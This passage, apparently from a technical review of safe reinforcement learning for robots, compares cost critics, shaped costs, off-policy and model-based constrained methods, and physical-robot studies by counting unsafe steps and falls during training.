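Larger batches would make both estimates steadier. But a batch needs 598 episodes to have a 95 percent chance of including at least one fall. Collecting them would take more than three hours, and the robot would have to run the same over-budget policy throughout.

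### Caution based on disagreement between critics

Wu and colleagues counter underestimation with several cost critics that start from different random weights and train on the same data. Their algorithm, CAL, replaces the single prediction with an upper estimate:

mean of the predictions + k · (standard deviation of the predictions)

If four critics predict 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 falls, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.11. With k = 0.5, the value used on most tasks, the upper estimate is 0.31. CAL uses this estimate to update both λ and the policy. It also adds the squared penalty of the augmented Lagrangian methods described earlier. The penalty steadies the policy, so the critics' predictions gradually move closer together.

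CAL used four critics on speed-limited robots and six on navigation tasks, and had fewer violations during training than the other off-policy methods tested. With k set to zero, it had significantly more violations and never found a policy within the cost budget on two navigation tasks. A very large k limited the reward.

The method depends on the critics' predictions differing when a danger is unfamiliar. If a robot has never fallen, all the critics may predict zero, so the upper estimate is zero for any k. Wu and colleagues observed a milder form of this problem on PointButton2, where costs are sparse and the upper estimate did not exceed the true cost early in training. It did exceed the true cost from the start on a speed-limited hopping robot, where the cost is the speed itself and every step provides information.

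*COP-Q* (2026), which uses the covariance between critics' predictions, reports a similar limit. When the safety signal was reduced to a binary indicator of whether the robot stayed upright, the critics' predictions differed much less. The method lost its safety advantage over an ordinary pair of critics, and training became particularly unstable for a hopper and a humanoid.

Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, tested whether better exploration would help. Their algorithm, COX-Q, learns the distribution of future costs and restricts exploratory actions that would raise cost. On tasks with a speed limit, this restriction kept training costs below the budget. On navigation tasks with sparse costs, COX-Q performed about equally with and without the restriction. The critic underestimated cost early in training, and the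 policies exceeded the cost budget. Li and colleagues conclude that this underestimation is the main bottleneck when costs are sparse.

They also counted collisions and road departures in a driving simulator, with a cost of 10 per event and a budget of 0.01. The table covers one 512,000-step run per method, excluding the first 5,120 steps.

| Scenario | SAC-Lag | CAL | COX-Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking | 1,570 | 1,544 | 1,665 |
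| Intersection | 1,755 | 739 | 1,123 |
| T-junction | 1,965 | 1,675 | 1,794 |

CAL had 58 percent fewer unsafe events than SAC-Lag at the intersection, but only 2 percent fewer when overtaking. Other cars there change lanes instantly and without signalling, so the critic's training data contain little that predicts an unsafe event. With only one run each, the smaller differences could be due to chance. All three methods still had hundreds of unsafe events, even though the budget was close to zero.

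### Training a critic to overestimate risk

*Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) assumes that the only safety signal is 0 while the robot is operating and 1 when it fails, which ends the episode. The expected cost is then the probability of failure. The paper's method, CSC, trains a single critic rather than relying on disagreement among several. It adds a training term that raises the predicted risk of actions the current policy is likely to choose and lowers it for actions already in the data. The critic therefore predicts a higher risk for an action that the policy is likely to choose but has rarely tried than for a familiar one.

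Before the robot moves, CSC draws up to 100 candidate actions until one has a predicted risk of at most

ε = (1 − γ)(χ − V̂)

where χ is the permitted probability of failure per episode and V̂ is the failure rate in the previous round. If no candidate passes, the robot takes the one with the lowest predicted risk. With χ = 0.03, γ = 0.99 and a previous failure rate of 0.01, the threshold is 0.0002. This threshold is also sensitive to luck. After 30 episodes without a failure it relaxes to 0.0003, while a single failure in 30 makes it negative, and every candidate fails the test.

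Overestimating costs can, in theory, offset the error in a trust-region update. CSC's bound on the failure probability subtracts Δ/(1 − γ) from CPO's bound, where Δ is the amount by which the critic overestimates the average cost advantage, and adds a sampling error. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, Δ must be about 14 times the largest average cost advantage in any state to cancel the trust-region error in CPO's bound. If that advantage is 0.06, Δ must be 0.84, on a scale where certain failure is 1. Bharadhwaj and colleagues acknowledge that overestimates this large could lead CSC to reject every action, so they stop after 100 candidates.

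The experimental results are more encouraging than the bound. The experiments covered two navigation tasks, two pushing tasks with a simulated Panda arm, and a task with a simulated Laikago quadruped, with four seeds each. CSC reduced failures by up to 50 percent compared with earlier safe exploration methods and earned similar or higher reward. One of those methods used 20 safety critics, so deliberate overestimation worked better here than relying on disagreement among critics.

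Failures still occurred with χ = 0, mainly because the critic was inaccurate early in training. The average failure rate fell below the permitted level after about 500 episodes. At 500 steps per episode and 50 commands per second, that would take a robot about 83 minutes, and most of the damage could happen in that time.

### Replaying failures and predicting survival

A laboratory can also train its critic more often on the few falls it has recorded. If the critic trains on random batches of 256 steps drawn from 200,000 stored steps that include one fall, only about one batch in 780 contains the fall. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) stores safe and unsafe data separately and draws from both, so the critic continues to train on failures even when they become rare. Its critic conservatively estimates the probability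 of staying safe over the next H steps.

Replaying failures too often distorts the estimated probabilities. If 1 percent of the stored data is unsafe but half of each training sample comes from the unsafe store, a state with a true risk of 1 percent will appear to have a risk of 50 percent unless the estimate is corrected. Labels can also go out of date as the policy changes. The physics of a stumble stays the same, but whether a stance leads to a fall within H steps depends on what the robot does next. A stance that led to a fall under an early policy may be harmless for one that has learned to recover.

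Other recent work predicts survival instead of counting costs. Jang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *EigenSafe*, object to critics whose scores do not correspond to an actual probability. Over a long horizon, almost any robot will eventually fail, so its chance of surviving forever is zero from every state and is useless for comparing them. Jang and colleagues instead approximate the chance of surviving t steps from state s by

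constant · φ(s) · g^t

where φ(s) describes how safe the state is compared with others, and g describes how safe the policy is overall. They learn both from recorded trajectories, without a model of the dynamics. On simulated control tasks, the approach achieved results comparable to recent methods in both reward and safety. Rare failures remain hard to measure in this form. A policy that falls in 0.5 percent of its 1,000-step episodes has g ≈ 0.999995, and one that falls twice as often has g ≈ 0.99999.

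*Arrive and Survive* (2026) deals with robots that learn to reach goals and whose only safety signal is that a failure ends the episode. The usual training method compares only the futures that the robot survived to record, which makes dangerous actions look too good. For example, if the robot survives half its jumps and reaches the goal in 80 percent of those, the true success rate is 40 percent. Correcting for the missing survival probability improved survival and goal-reaching in navigation and locomotion tasks. This correction does not apply to costs that leave the episode running, or to problems with a cost budget.

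### Costs that give a warning

A denser cost is easier to estimate. Suppose a robot tilts past 20 degrees in one episode out of five, and one such tilt in 40 ends in a fall. The fall rate is then 0.5 percent, but a batch of 30 episodes contains six with a tilt on average. The chance that a batch has no tilts is 0.1 percent, compared with 86 percent for no falls. However, the designer has to know that tilt matters, and a budget for tilts controls falls only while the ratio between them stays the same. If the robot becomes better at recovering, for example, it could safely tilt more often.

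*AutoCost* (He, Zhao and Liu, 2023) compared several cost functions for a point robot that had to reach goals without entering hazards. The researchers wanted a final policy with no violations.

| Cost signal | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|
| Original cost, limit of 0 | violations remain | violations remain |
| Original cost, limit of −1 | no violations, much less reward | violations remain |
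| Cost for each step towards the nearest hazard | no violations, much less reward | almost no violations, satisfactory reward |
| Original cost plus a learned cost | no violations, somewhat less reward | no violations, somewhat less reward |

The cost in the third row is max(0, previous distance − current distance), so moving away from a hazard does not reduce the accumulated cost. He et al. also tried the version without the maximum, and it failed. With a single hazard, that version's total over an episode is the starting distance minus the final distance, so a robot could drive through the hazard and cancel the cost by leaving on the other side.

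The learned cost is a neural network with 41 parameters whose only inputs are the distance sensors for hazards. An evolutionary search starts with 50 random versions and trains a policy with each. It then keeps the best tenth and varies them to produce the next 50. The winning network gives a positive cost to positions close to a hazard, much like the failure predictor that Achiam and colleagues added to CPO, but the search selects the network for its effect on the final policy. A hand-tuned margin three times the normal size also eliminated violations, but with much less reward.

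The same learned cost worked on a pushing task, with solid pillars in place of hazards, and on a car robot. On the four-legged Doggo robot, PPO-Lagrangian learned a policy without violations using this cost, but CPO did not. Only the converged policies were free of violations, since the robots still entered hazards while learning.

The search is also unsuitable for hardware, because He and colleagues trained both CPO and PPO-Lagrangian with every candidate cost, for a total of 100 policies per stage. Finding the cost in simulation and transferring it to a physical robot is more realistic, provided the real sensors give readings similar to the simulated ones.

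### What a robot can know before its first fall

None of these methods lets a robot without prior knowledge avoid every failure. Bharadhwaj and colleagues acknowledge this for purely online learning from a binary signal. Even a robot that never repeated a mistake would have to fail once for each kind of danger it could not infer from the others.

An algorithm can learn partly from recorded failures, so it needs fewer new ones. Bharadhwaj and colleagues gave each algorithm 1,000 recorded steps from a car navigation task, each labelled safe or unsafe. Failures decreased for every method, especially CSC. Gao and colleagues suggest filling MICE's memory from existing data when collecting unsafe examples is too expensive, as in autonomous driving.

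*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) gives a more direct comparison by testing the same method with a critic trained beforehand and with one that learns during the run. The agent chooses among options, which are actions that last several steps, and the critic estimates the probability that each is safe. On a large simulated map, learning the critic online reduced total violations by 87 percent compared with PPO using options, and by 83 percent compared with the Lagrangian version of that baseline. With the pretrained critic, there were almost no violations. Much of the remaining violations with the online critic therefore came from the need to learn which options were unsafe. Pretraining moves that learning to an earlier stage, which helps only if the failures it learns from happen in simulation or are already on record.

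Successful demonstrations are a weaker substitute. They show a policy how to stay upright, which reduces early falls, but all their safety labels are zero. A critic trained on them alone therefore cannot distinguish a dangerous action from one the demonstrator had no reason to take.

A model of the robot's dynamics can simulate some of the missing failures. If the model predicts that the robot cannot recover from a 40-degree tilt at a certain speed, the critic can train on that fall without the robot actually falling. The prediction has to be accurate close to the fall, where a robot that has never fallen has the least data to check it.

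## Off-policy and model-based methods that need less experience

Training for fewer steps can also reduce falls. A method that takes T steps at an average cost rate ρ incurs a total cost of ρT. At a rate of 0.02 over 10 million steps, that is 200,000 unsafe steps. A method that learns the same task in 1 million steps at three times the rate has 60,000. The faster method has fewer violations whenever it cuts the number of steps by a larger factor than it raises the cost rate.

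Published cost rates tend to make short runs look worse than they are. Suppose a robot takes 50,000 unsafe steps in its first 500,000, and 1 percent of its steps are unsafe after that. If training stops at 1 million steps, it has taken 55,000 unsafe steps, a rate of 0.055. If training continues to 10 million, the total rises to 145,000 but the rate falls to 0.0145. A fair comparison would stop each method when it first reaches the same return within the budget and count the unsafe steps up to that point.

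The argument is weakest for rare dangers. A policy that falls once per 200,000 steps on average has a 61 percent chance of getting through 100,000 steps without falling. A method that finishes training in that time may produce a policy that walks well but was trained without any examples of falls.

### SAC-Lagrangian

Soft actor-critic (SAC) is an off-policy algorithm that values some randomness in the policy as well as return. SAC-Lagrangian, or SAC-Lag, adds a cost critic and a multiplier. The robot stores every step in a replay buffer as a record of the state s, action a, reward r, cost c and next state s′. The algorithm then draws a random batch of records, picks a new action a′ in each s′ from the current policy, and moves its two critics towards these targets:

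Q(s, a): r + γ·(Q(s′, a′) − w·log π(a′|s′))

Q_C(s, a): c + γ·Q_C(s′, a′)

Here w is the value placed on randomness. The policy update raises the average, over the stored states, of

Q(s, a) − λ·Q_C(s, a) − w·log π(a|s)

with a drawn from the current policy. The multiplier update is

λ ← max(0, λ + α·(average Q_C(s, a) − d))

where d is now a limit on discounted future cost. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *SafeRL-Kit*, give the same scheme for TD3, which has no randomness term, and credit it to a 2020 paper by Ha and co-authors.

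An off-policy critic has to extrapolate when the robot reaches states that rarely appear in old data. The size of the buffer determines how old the data can be. Eckel and colleagues used a buffer of 500,000 steps on the Safety-Gymnasium tasks. Once it is full, the average record is 250,000 steps old. The policy update also averages over the stored states, so it gives the most weight to those that earlier policies visited.

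The multiplier update is also unreliable because the constraint concerns the cost of an episode under the current policy, but the average Q_C covers states from many old policies. Suppose 90 percent of the stored states are on open floor, where the expected future cost is 0.5, and the rest are in a cluttered corner, where it is 6 and where the robot now spends most of its time. The average is 1.05, so with a limit of 2 the multiplier falls while the robot keeps hitting things. Later, a buffer full of dangerous states can keep λ high for a policy that no longer visits them.

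In the SAC version of SDLA, Yu and colleagues avoid this by training the critics and the policy from the replay buffer but calculating λ from recent training or evaluation episodes. The estimate is then up to date, though noisier. On hardware, any violations during evaluation episodes would also have to count towards the robot's total.

### Does reusing data reduce violations?

Zhang and colleagues tested the off-policy Lagrangian method on two driving tasks with five seeds each. On a speed-limit task, its cost rate was 0.06 over 500,000 steps, or about 30,000 unsafe steps, while unconstrained TD3 exceeded the limit almost all the time. On MetaDrive, where the car must avoid collisions and stay on the road, the rate was 0.02 over 1 million steps, or about 20,000 unsafe steps, and the car completed 74 percent of its trips. An on-policy method that needed 10 million steps would have to keep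 its rate down to 0.002 to have as few unsafe steps. Zhang and colleagues did not run an on-policy method on these tasks, and their figure of 10 million steps comes from Safety Gym.

They also found that the multiplier oscillated and that results depended heavily on its learning rate. Replacing the multiplier with a fixed penalty on predicted cost above the limit reduced the cost rate to 0.02 on the speed-limit task and 0.01 on MetaDrive. Reward increased on the speed-limit task, and the success rate on MetaDrive stayed almost the same.

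The comparison by Eckel and colleagues is less favourable, but it removed the main advantage of off-policy learning by giving every algorithm the same 10 million steps. At the rates they measured, SAC-Lag would have fewer unsafe steps than TRPO-Lagrangian only if it trained for less than 83 percent as many steps on PointGoal1, 52 percent on PointCircle1 and 24 percent on HopperVelocity. That may be achievable, but SAC-Lag's final policies were over budget on all three tasks, so it is unclear when training should have stopped.

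Their settings also made little use of stored data. The off-policy methods made five updates per episode with batches of 256 records, so they used each record from a 1,000-step episode about 1.3 times on average. The algorithm listed in *SafeRL-Kit* makes one update per step, so it uses each record about 256 times. Off-policy training on the Safety-Gymnasium tasks also began with 50,000 random actions. A wheeled robot might survive that, but 17 minutes of random motor commands would be a bad way to start training a legged robot.

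Training in fewer steps helps little if the final policy is worse. Yu and colleagues tested SAC-Lag and PPO-Lagrangian on five simulated robots with speed limits. SAC-Lag's final policy was over budget on three robots, and PPO-Lagrangian's on one. SAC-Lag also earned clearly less reward than PPO-Lagrangian on four robots and about the same on the fifth.

### Constraining the tail with WCSAC

Worst-case soft actor-critic (WCSAC) keeps SAC-Lag's structure but replaces the expected cost with its CVaR, the average over a chosen worst fraction of outcomes. In its basic form, it trains a further critic to estimate the standard deviation σ_C of future cost and treats the cost as normally distributed. The constraint then applies to

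Q_C + k·σ_C

with k ≈ 0.80 for the worst half of outcomes and 1.75 for the worst tenth. If the mean cost is 20 and the standard deviation is 10, the worst half averages 28. With a budget of 25, SAC-Lag would lower λ and WCSAC would raise it.

The normal approximation is poor for rare, severe costs. The earlier policy, which has 1,000 unsafe steps in each of 2.5 percent of its episodes, has a cost standard deviation of 156. The formula estimates an average cost of about 150 over the worst half of episodes, but the true average is 50. Overestimating the cost is a cautious error, but the critics can learn about the severe costs only from episodes in which they occur.

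On the second of the four Circle2D levels that Eckel and colleagues built, WCSAC had about 70,000 unsafe steps in a million, the fewest of the five algorithms, while SAC-Lag had 200,000. Both final policies were within the limit, but WCSAC's return was −18.1 and SAC-Lag's was −13.7, where the best possible return is between −11 and −12. WCSAC had learned to stay in a safe position far from the goal. On PointGoal1, it had more unsafe steps than SAC-Lag and a lower return, so constraining the tail of the cost distribution does not reliably make training safer.

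### Learning a model and practising inside it

Model-based methods reduce the need for real experience further. They use the robot's data to learn a model of how the world responds to its actions, then train the policy mostly on experience simulated by that model.

The clearest example is LAMBDA, which *Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models* (As, Usmanova and colleagues, 2022) tests on six Safety Gym tasks. The robot sees only 64 × 64 camera images. A neural network called a world model compresses them into a short description of the state and predicts the next state, the reward and the cost. After each real episode of 1,000 steps, LAMBDA makes 100 updates. In each update, it trains the world model on stored sequences, then each of five versions of the model predicts 15 steps ahead from the same 1,600 stored states. LAMBDA therefore generates 12,000 predicted steps for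 every real step. Two critics estimate the reward and cost beyond the 15 steps.

The multiplier update uses the imagined cost:

λ ← max(0, λ + μ·(imagined J_C − d))

where μ is a step size that grows during training. A squared penalty, as in the augmented Lagrangian methods described earlier, is added to the policy's objective. PPO-Lagrangian can raise λ only after the robot has exceeded the budget. LAMBDA can raise it as soon as the model predicts that a new policy would do so. It still needs some real experience of hazards first, because it learns the cost from data, and it starts with random actions and a multiplier of one millionth.

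*SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) combined a newer world model with planning. In one version, the planner simulates many short action sequences before every step and scales each one's predicted cost up to a full episode. For example, a predicted cost of 0.3 over 15 steps scales to 20 per 1,000 steps. If enough sequences are within the limit, the planner keeps the ones of these with the highest predicted reward. Otherwise it keeps the sequences with the lowest predicted cost. It then samples new sequences similar to the ones it kept and repeats the process several times. The robot carries out only the first action of the result.

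Another version, closer to LAMBDA, trains a policy in imagination, which avoids the delay of planning at every step. After 2 million steps on five camera-based tasks, it earned about as much reward as LAMBDA, with 94.3 percent less cost in test episodes run after training. Huang and colleagues also report safe behaviour from the start of training.

### How model errors cause violations

A policy trained in imagination is optimized against the model's predictions, including the wrong ones. For example, if a robot slides 0.5 metres when it brakes but the model predicts 0.4, a policy that starts braking 0.45 metres from an obstacle never collides in imagination. It also arrives sooner than one that brakes earlier, so training favours it, and more imagined practice reinforces the choice. The error becomes apparent only when the real robot hits the obstacle. Critic underestimation causes a similar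 problem, but a single error in the dynamics model can distort the predicted states, rewards and costs together.

Small errors also accumulate, because each imagined step starts from the previous prediction. If the model's error at each step adds 1 percent to the predicted speed, the prediction is 16 percent too high after 15 steps. Shorter imagined sequences limit this error, but the method then relies on the critics to estimate everything after the sequence ends.

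Model errors also affect the multiplier. If the imagined cost is 10, the true cost is 40 and the budget is 25, LAMBDA lowers λ in each of its 100 updates after the episode, even though the episode was well over budget. One version of SafeDreamer instead updates its multiplier from the measured cost of real episodes, using the PID rule described earlier. This corrects the mistake, but only after the violation. Imagined cost lets the multiplier respond earlier if the model is accurate, but not if the model underestimates the cost.

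Huang and colleagues found that the size of the world model's internal state and how they trained the model to reconstruct its observations strongly affected how far SafeDreamer could reduce cost. They also say that Safe SLAC, another model-based method, stopped becoming safer because its model was inaccurate. But even a planner with access to the true simulator struggled to stay safe on PointButton1, where obstacles move, because it planned only a few steps ahead and had no cost critic.

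### Optimism about reward, pessimism about cost

A method that keeps several plausible models can use their disagreement as a warning. LAMBDA draws its five versions of the world model from an approximate probability distribution over the model's weights. It takes the highest of the five predicted returns and the highest of the five predicted costs, which may come from different versions. Suppose the versions predict returns of 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 for a new policy, and costs of 15, 18, 20, 22 and 31. The average cost of 21.2 is within a budget of 25, but LAMBDA uses 31 and so pushes the policy towards safety. It uses 12 for the return, which encourages the robot to try behaviour that might turn out well.

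When As and colleagues replaced both maximums with averages, the policies were less safe and earned less reward. Being optimistic about cost, by using the lowest of the 15 predictions, is acceptable only in a simulator, where violations do no damage.

Pessimism about the models' cost predictions makes the policy aim below the budget. If the predictions have a standard deviation of 5, the highest of five is on average about 6 above the mean, and the highest of 30 is about 10 above it. With a budget of 25, the policy would have to aim for a mean cost of about 19 or 15, respectively. The margin shrinks as more data bring the predictions closer together. But, as with ensembles of critics, the predictions can all be similar and still fail to reflect a danger that is absent from the models' data.

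Optimistic exploration can also leave a robot stuck with a small set of policies known to be safe. The robot gathers data where the reward could be high, but the data needed to prove a better route safe may lie somewhere unrewarding.

*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija et al., 2024) plans towards what its model is uncertain about while remaining pessimistic about the constraints. It first explores without regard to reward, then switches to the task. Under regularity assumptions, the method is provably safe throughout learning and finds a near-optimal policy in finite time. The practical version handles camera images but uses heuristics to approximate the worst case over all plausible models, so the proof does not fully apply to it.

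### Requiring every sampled model to be safe

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (SBSRL, May 2026), which requires a policy to stay within budget in every sampled model, closes part of this gap. It draws its models before the robot has gathered any data and corrects them as data arrive. If a model predicts a tilt of 12 degrees and the data support 8 ± 2, SBSRL changes the prediction to 10. With high probability, these corrections never move a model further from the truth.

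Even the best sampled model differs slightly from the real robot, so the method also tightens the budget by

ζ·√n·T²·C_max/σ

where ζ is the largest error in any state variable, n the number of state variables, T the episode length, C_max the largest cost per step and σ the size of the random disturbances. With n = 4, T = 100, C_max = 1 and σ = 0.1, the formula gives 200,000ζ. To lose only one unit of budget, the best model would have to be accurate to within 0.000005. The number of models needed to guarantee that is far beyond anything a laboratory could compute.

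SBSRL handles exploration with a second constraint, which sets a minimum for how much the robot is expected to learn from the next episode. If the most rewarding safe policy meets this minimum, the robot runs that policy. Exploration ends when no safe policy can meet the minimum. On a pendulum task, SBSRL reached a near-optimal policy sooner than versions of ActSafe that spent their first three or five episodes only exploring.

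The experiments used 30 models and much smaller safety margins than the theory requires. The tasks were a pendulum with a limit on its rotation speed and a cart with a pole, with a limit on the cart's position. Across five seeds, SBSRL met these limits in every training episode, except that one way of sampling the models led to small violations on the cart. The largest violation in each of those runs averaged 0.025 across the five seeds, against a limit of 1.5. A version that constrained only the average model violated the limits on both tasks.

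Constraints on speed and position are favourable cases because they give a signal at every step, and the planner can calculate the cost of a state without having visited it. The LAMBDA paper suggests that this kind of prior knowledge might let a robot learn its constraints entirely in imagination. A collision with an unfamiliar object gives no signal in advance.

For larger robots, SBSRL uses five neural networks, and its formal guarantee no longer applies. On five simulated tasks, including ones with a humanoid and a quadruped, it stayed within budget throughout online training in 25 runs per task. MBPO, a similar method without pessimism, exceeded the budget on some of these tasks. But SBSRL had first trained on data recorded from another policy, which may have been unsafe. Any violations by that policy belong in the total, unless they happened in a simulator or the recordings already existed.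 The same approach has trained a real race car, again starting from recorded data.

### Unsafe steps over whole runs

The results for LAMBDA provide the most direct test of whether model-based learning reduces violations. As and colleagues report cost rates for entire runs, which can be converted into counts. LAMBDA trained for 1 million steps on the first three tasks in the table and 2 million on the others. The comparison methods trained for 10 million steps, or 100 million with the four-legged Doggo robot. Returns are relative to unconstrained PPO.

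| Task | LAMBDA: return | LAMBDA: unsafe steps | PPO-Lagrangian: return | PPO-Lagrangian: unsafe steps | CPO: return | CPO: unsafe steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 1.08 | 34,000 | 0.24 | 290,000 | 0.90 | 420,000 |
| PointGoal2 | 0.90 | 43,000 | 0.09 | 660,000 | 0.31 | 710,000 |
| CarGoal1 | 1.28 | 36,000 | 0.26 | 240,000 | 1.58 | 470,000 |
| PointPush1 | 0.20 | 34,000 | 0.19 | 140,000 | 1.61 | 380,000 |
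| PointButton1 | 0.29 | 76,000 | 0.06 | 300,000 | 0.52 | 620,000 |
| DoggoGoal1 | 5.40 | 92,000 | −0.89 | 4.2 million | −0.72 | 4.6 million |

LAMBDA took 4 to 46 times fewer unsafe steps than PPO-Lagrangian and finished with a higher return on every task. Its average cost rate, relative to PPO's, was about 15 percent higher than PPO-Lagrangian's, so the whole reduction came from shorter training. The reduction also holds at equal return on the two PointGoal tasks and with Doggo, unless the other methods briefly reached LAMBDA's return early in training and then lost it. LAMBDA learned from camera images, while the other methods used the simulator's idealized lidar.

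The comparison with CPO is less clear on the other three tasks, where CPO earned a higher return. On CarGoal1, CPO at its average rate would take about 760,000 steps to accumulate LAMBDA's 36,000 unsafe steps, so it could match LAMBDA if it reached the same return by then. But CPO finished over budget on all six tasks, so it would not have produced an acceptable policy by the usual standard.

The exception is PointPush1, where the box that the robot has to push hides the goal from LAMBDA's camera, and LAMBDA never learned the task properly. TRPO-Lagrangian had almost the same cost rate as LAMBDA and finished with a return of 0.71. As and colleagues report that the older methods needed fewer steps to match LAMBDA on this task. LAMBDA's lower total cost probably reflects only its shorter run. When the box was partly transparent, LAMBDA solved the task safely.

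LAMBDA's final policies were within budget on all six tasks, but during training it exceeded the budget on every task except PointPush1. Its training rates on the other five were 0.034 to 0.046, while the budget corresponds to a rate of 0.025. The counts also leave out evaluations, each of which ran ten more episodes, or 10,000 steps, that a physical robot would have to perform too.

It is harder to say how much SafeDreamer improves on this, because its large advantage over LAMBDA is in final cost.

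LAMBDA took 34,000 unsafe steps in a million training steps on PointGoal1. At 50 commands per second, that would be 11 minutes inside hazards during five and a half hours of training. A robot that could tolerate only five unsafe steps in a million would need a rate 6,800 times lower.

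## Constrained training on physical robots, and in simulation before deployment

LAMBDA's 34,000 unsafe steps happened in a simulator, like the other violations counted so far. A few laboratories have trained physical robots under constraints. Ha, Xu and colleagues taught Minitaur, a small four-legged robot, to walk with a Lagrangian version of SAC (*Learning to Walk in the Real World with Minimal Human Effort*, 2020). Bohez, Abdolmaleki and colleagues used another off-policy Lagrangian method on a Sawyer robot arm (*Value constrained model-free continuous control*, 2019). Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong trained a quadruped with penalty weights that follow a formula instead of a learned multiplier (*Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need*, 2025). Wendl, As and colleagues fine-tuned a remote-controlled race car with a model-based method and a fallback policy (*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*,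 2026). None of the four used PPO-Lagrangian or CPO on the real robot.

| Study | Robot | What the constraint limits | Training on the robot | Failures during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ha and colleagues | Minitaur, 7 kg | tilt of the torso | 1.5 hours for two gaits on flat ground, 4.5 and 5.5 hours on harder surfaces | 0, 0 and 2 manual resets on flat ground, 20 to 30 on harder surfaces; no count of falls |
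| Bohez and colleagues | Sawyer arm | time out of a camera's sight | about 2,500 learning steps | no count of collisions |
| Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong | quadruped | tilt of the body | less than an hour | no falls |
| Wendl and colleagues | race car | collisions and leaving the arena | fine-tuning, five runs | average cost within budget throughout |

### Minitaur

Minitaur's constraint uses a safety margin, which at each step is

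min(15° − |pitch|, 30° − |roll|)

The constraint requires the expected margin to be nonnegative. Tilt gives a warning before a fall, but the algorithm adjusts λ according to the average margin over stored steps, so level steps can offset a fall. A level robot has a margin of 15° and one lying on its side has a margin of −60°, so four level steps cancel one step on its side. A fall also ends the episode and forfeits the margin from all later steps, which gives the policy an incentive to stay upright, but only while λ is above zero.

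In an earlier run described in *Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a Minitaur learned one gait in 160,000 steps, or about two hours. Ha and colleagues needed about 60,000 steps per gait, and they attribute the reduction to updating the policy at every step. Training four gaits in one session, including left and right turns, took 320,000 steps. Learning to walk forward and backward took 200,000 steps on a soft mattress and 150,000 on doormats with crevices.

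The earlier work also required a person to intervene hundreds of times in a single run. With the new system, two of the three runs on flat ground needed no intervention, and the third needed two because the robot got stuck in a corner. This greatly reduces human effort, but the number of interventions does not measure violations. A hand-written controller stood the robot up after each fall, so a run with dozens of falls could still need no intervention.

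The training time gives only an upper limit on the number of falls. Two gaits at 60,000 steps each take 40 minutes at 50 commands per second, and the whole run took 90 minutes. Each reset took more than 12 seconds, so the other 50 minutes allow at most about 250 falls, and there could have been far fewer.

Ha and colleagues counted falls in simulation over five seeds. The constrained learner fell about 40 times before learning a successful policy, while SAC without a safety term fell more than 100 times. SAC with the best fixed penalty fell fewer times than either, but that count excludes falls in the runs needed to find the penalty.

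The physical robot had several other protections. A scheduler chose between forward and backward walking to keep the robot in its 5-by-2-metre area, and an episode ended early if the robot was about to leave. A filter smoothed the motor commands, the motor gains were low, and a box protected the robot's body. Minitaur is also light. It lands with about 14 joules of energy after a 20-centimetre drop, while a 60-kilogram robot lands with about 290 after a half-metre drop. Minitaur can therefore survive a number of falls that could destroy a larger robot.

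### An arm, a quadruped and a race car

The Sawyer arm held a cube in its gripper and had to move it to random targets in a 20-centimetre workspace. Several obstacles stood in front of a camera, and the arm had to keep the cube in view for at least 95 percent of steps. It could therefore hide the cube for at most 1.5 seconds of each 30-second episode.

Bohez and colleagues started the multiplier at its maximum, so the arm learned to keep the cube visible before it learned to reach the targets. It met the visibility limit after about 200 learning steps and reached its best performance on the targets after about 2,500. Starting there is better for hardware than starting at λ = 0. But the early violations were harmless, since the camera only lost sight of a cube. The constraint did not cover collisions with the obstacles, though a speed limit of 7 centimetres per second would have made most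 of them mild.

The same work uses a Minitaur robot only in simulation. The robot had to maintain a minimum walking speed, and a single multiplier made it alternate between walking too slowly and too fast. A separate multiplier for each state kept the speed closer to the target.

ROGER, the method that Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong used for their quadruped, adjusts the weights on reward and penalties according to how close the robot is to its limits. The weight on reward is 1 − Δ, where

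Δ = min(1, sum of (penalty/limit)²)

The remaining weight, Δ, is split among the penalties in proportion to their terms in the sum. In the simulated experiments, the penalties were the body's roll and pitch, each with a limit of 0.2 radians, or about 11°. If both are at 0.1 radians, each adds 0.25 to the sum and the reward keeps half its weight. If either reaches its limit, the reward has no weight. These weights do not accumulate from past violations, so they can respond without building up slowly as an ordinary multiplier does.

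The physical robot learned to walk from scratch within an hour and did not fall. The demonstrations included learning with a moving load and on slippery ground, loose gravel and uneven steps. Of the four studies, this is the most impressive result for a robot that started without a trained policy. For comparison with earlier constrained methods for quadrupeds, Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong cite about 1,300 violations per 1,000 episodes for interior-point policy optimization and 960 for CRPO. When a limit is exceeded by more than a set tolerance, CRPO ignores reward and only reduces cost.

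The adaptive weights may not fully explain the result, however. The controller produces rhythmic leg movements and explores by changing the gait once per episode, which avoids jolting the motors with random commands at every step. The joints that swing the legs sideways were locked. In simulation, on a 60-kilogram Unitree B1 with the same controller, a well-tuned fixed penalty led to only three violations in 25,000 steps. Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong also mention a six-legged robot that was rewarded only for speed but learned to walk in 20 minutes without falling, because its extra legs kept it stable.

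The race car had to reach a goal behind three tires. While the car touched an obstacle, its cost was its kinetic energy, so the cost of hitting a tire at 2 metres per second was four times the cost at 1 metre per second. A binary cost would have been the same at both speeds. Leaving the arena also incurred a cost.

The car started from a policy trained in a simulator. The method, SOOPER, switches back to that policy when the predicted cost of continuing becomes too high. By the end of training, the car earned about twice as much reward as the starting policy. A second set of five runs started from a policy trained on 25,000 recorded steps of real driving, and the cost again stayed within budget. Both results are averages over five runs, so a single run could have exceeded the budget.

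### What a few safe runs can show

An hour without a fall, or five training runs without a serious accident, is far from enough to show that accidents are rare. A robot that falls three times an hour on average still has a 5 percent chance of getting through an hour without falling. If every training run had a 45 percent chance of a serious accident, five runs in a row would still avoid one about 5 percent of the time.

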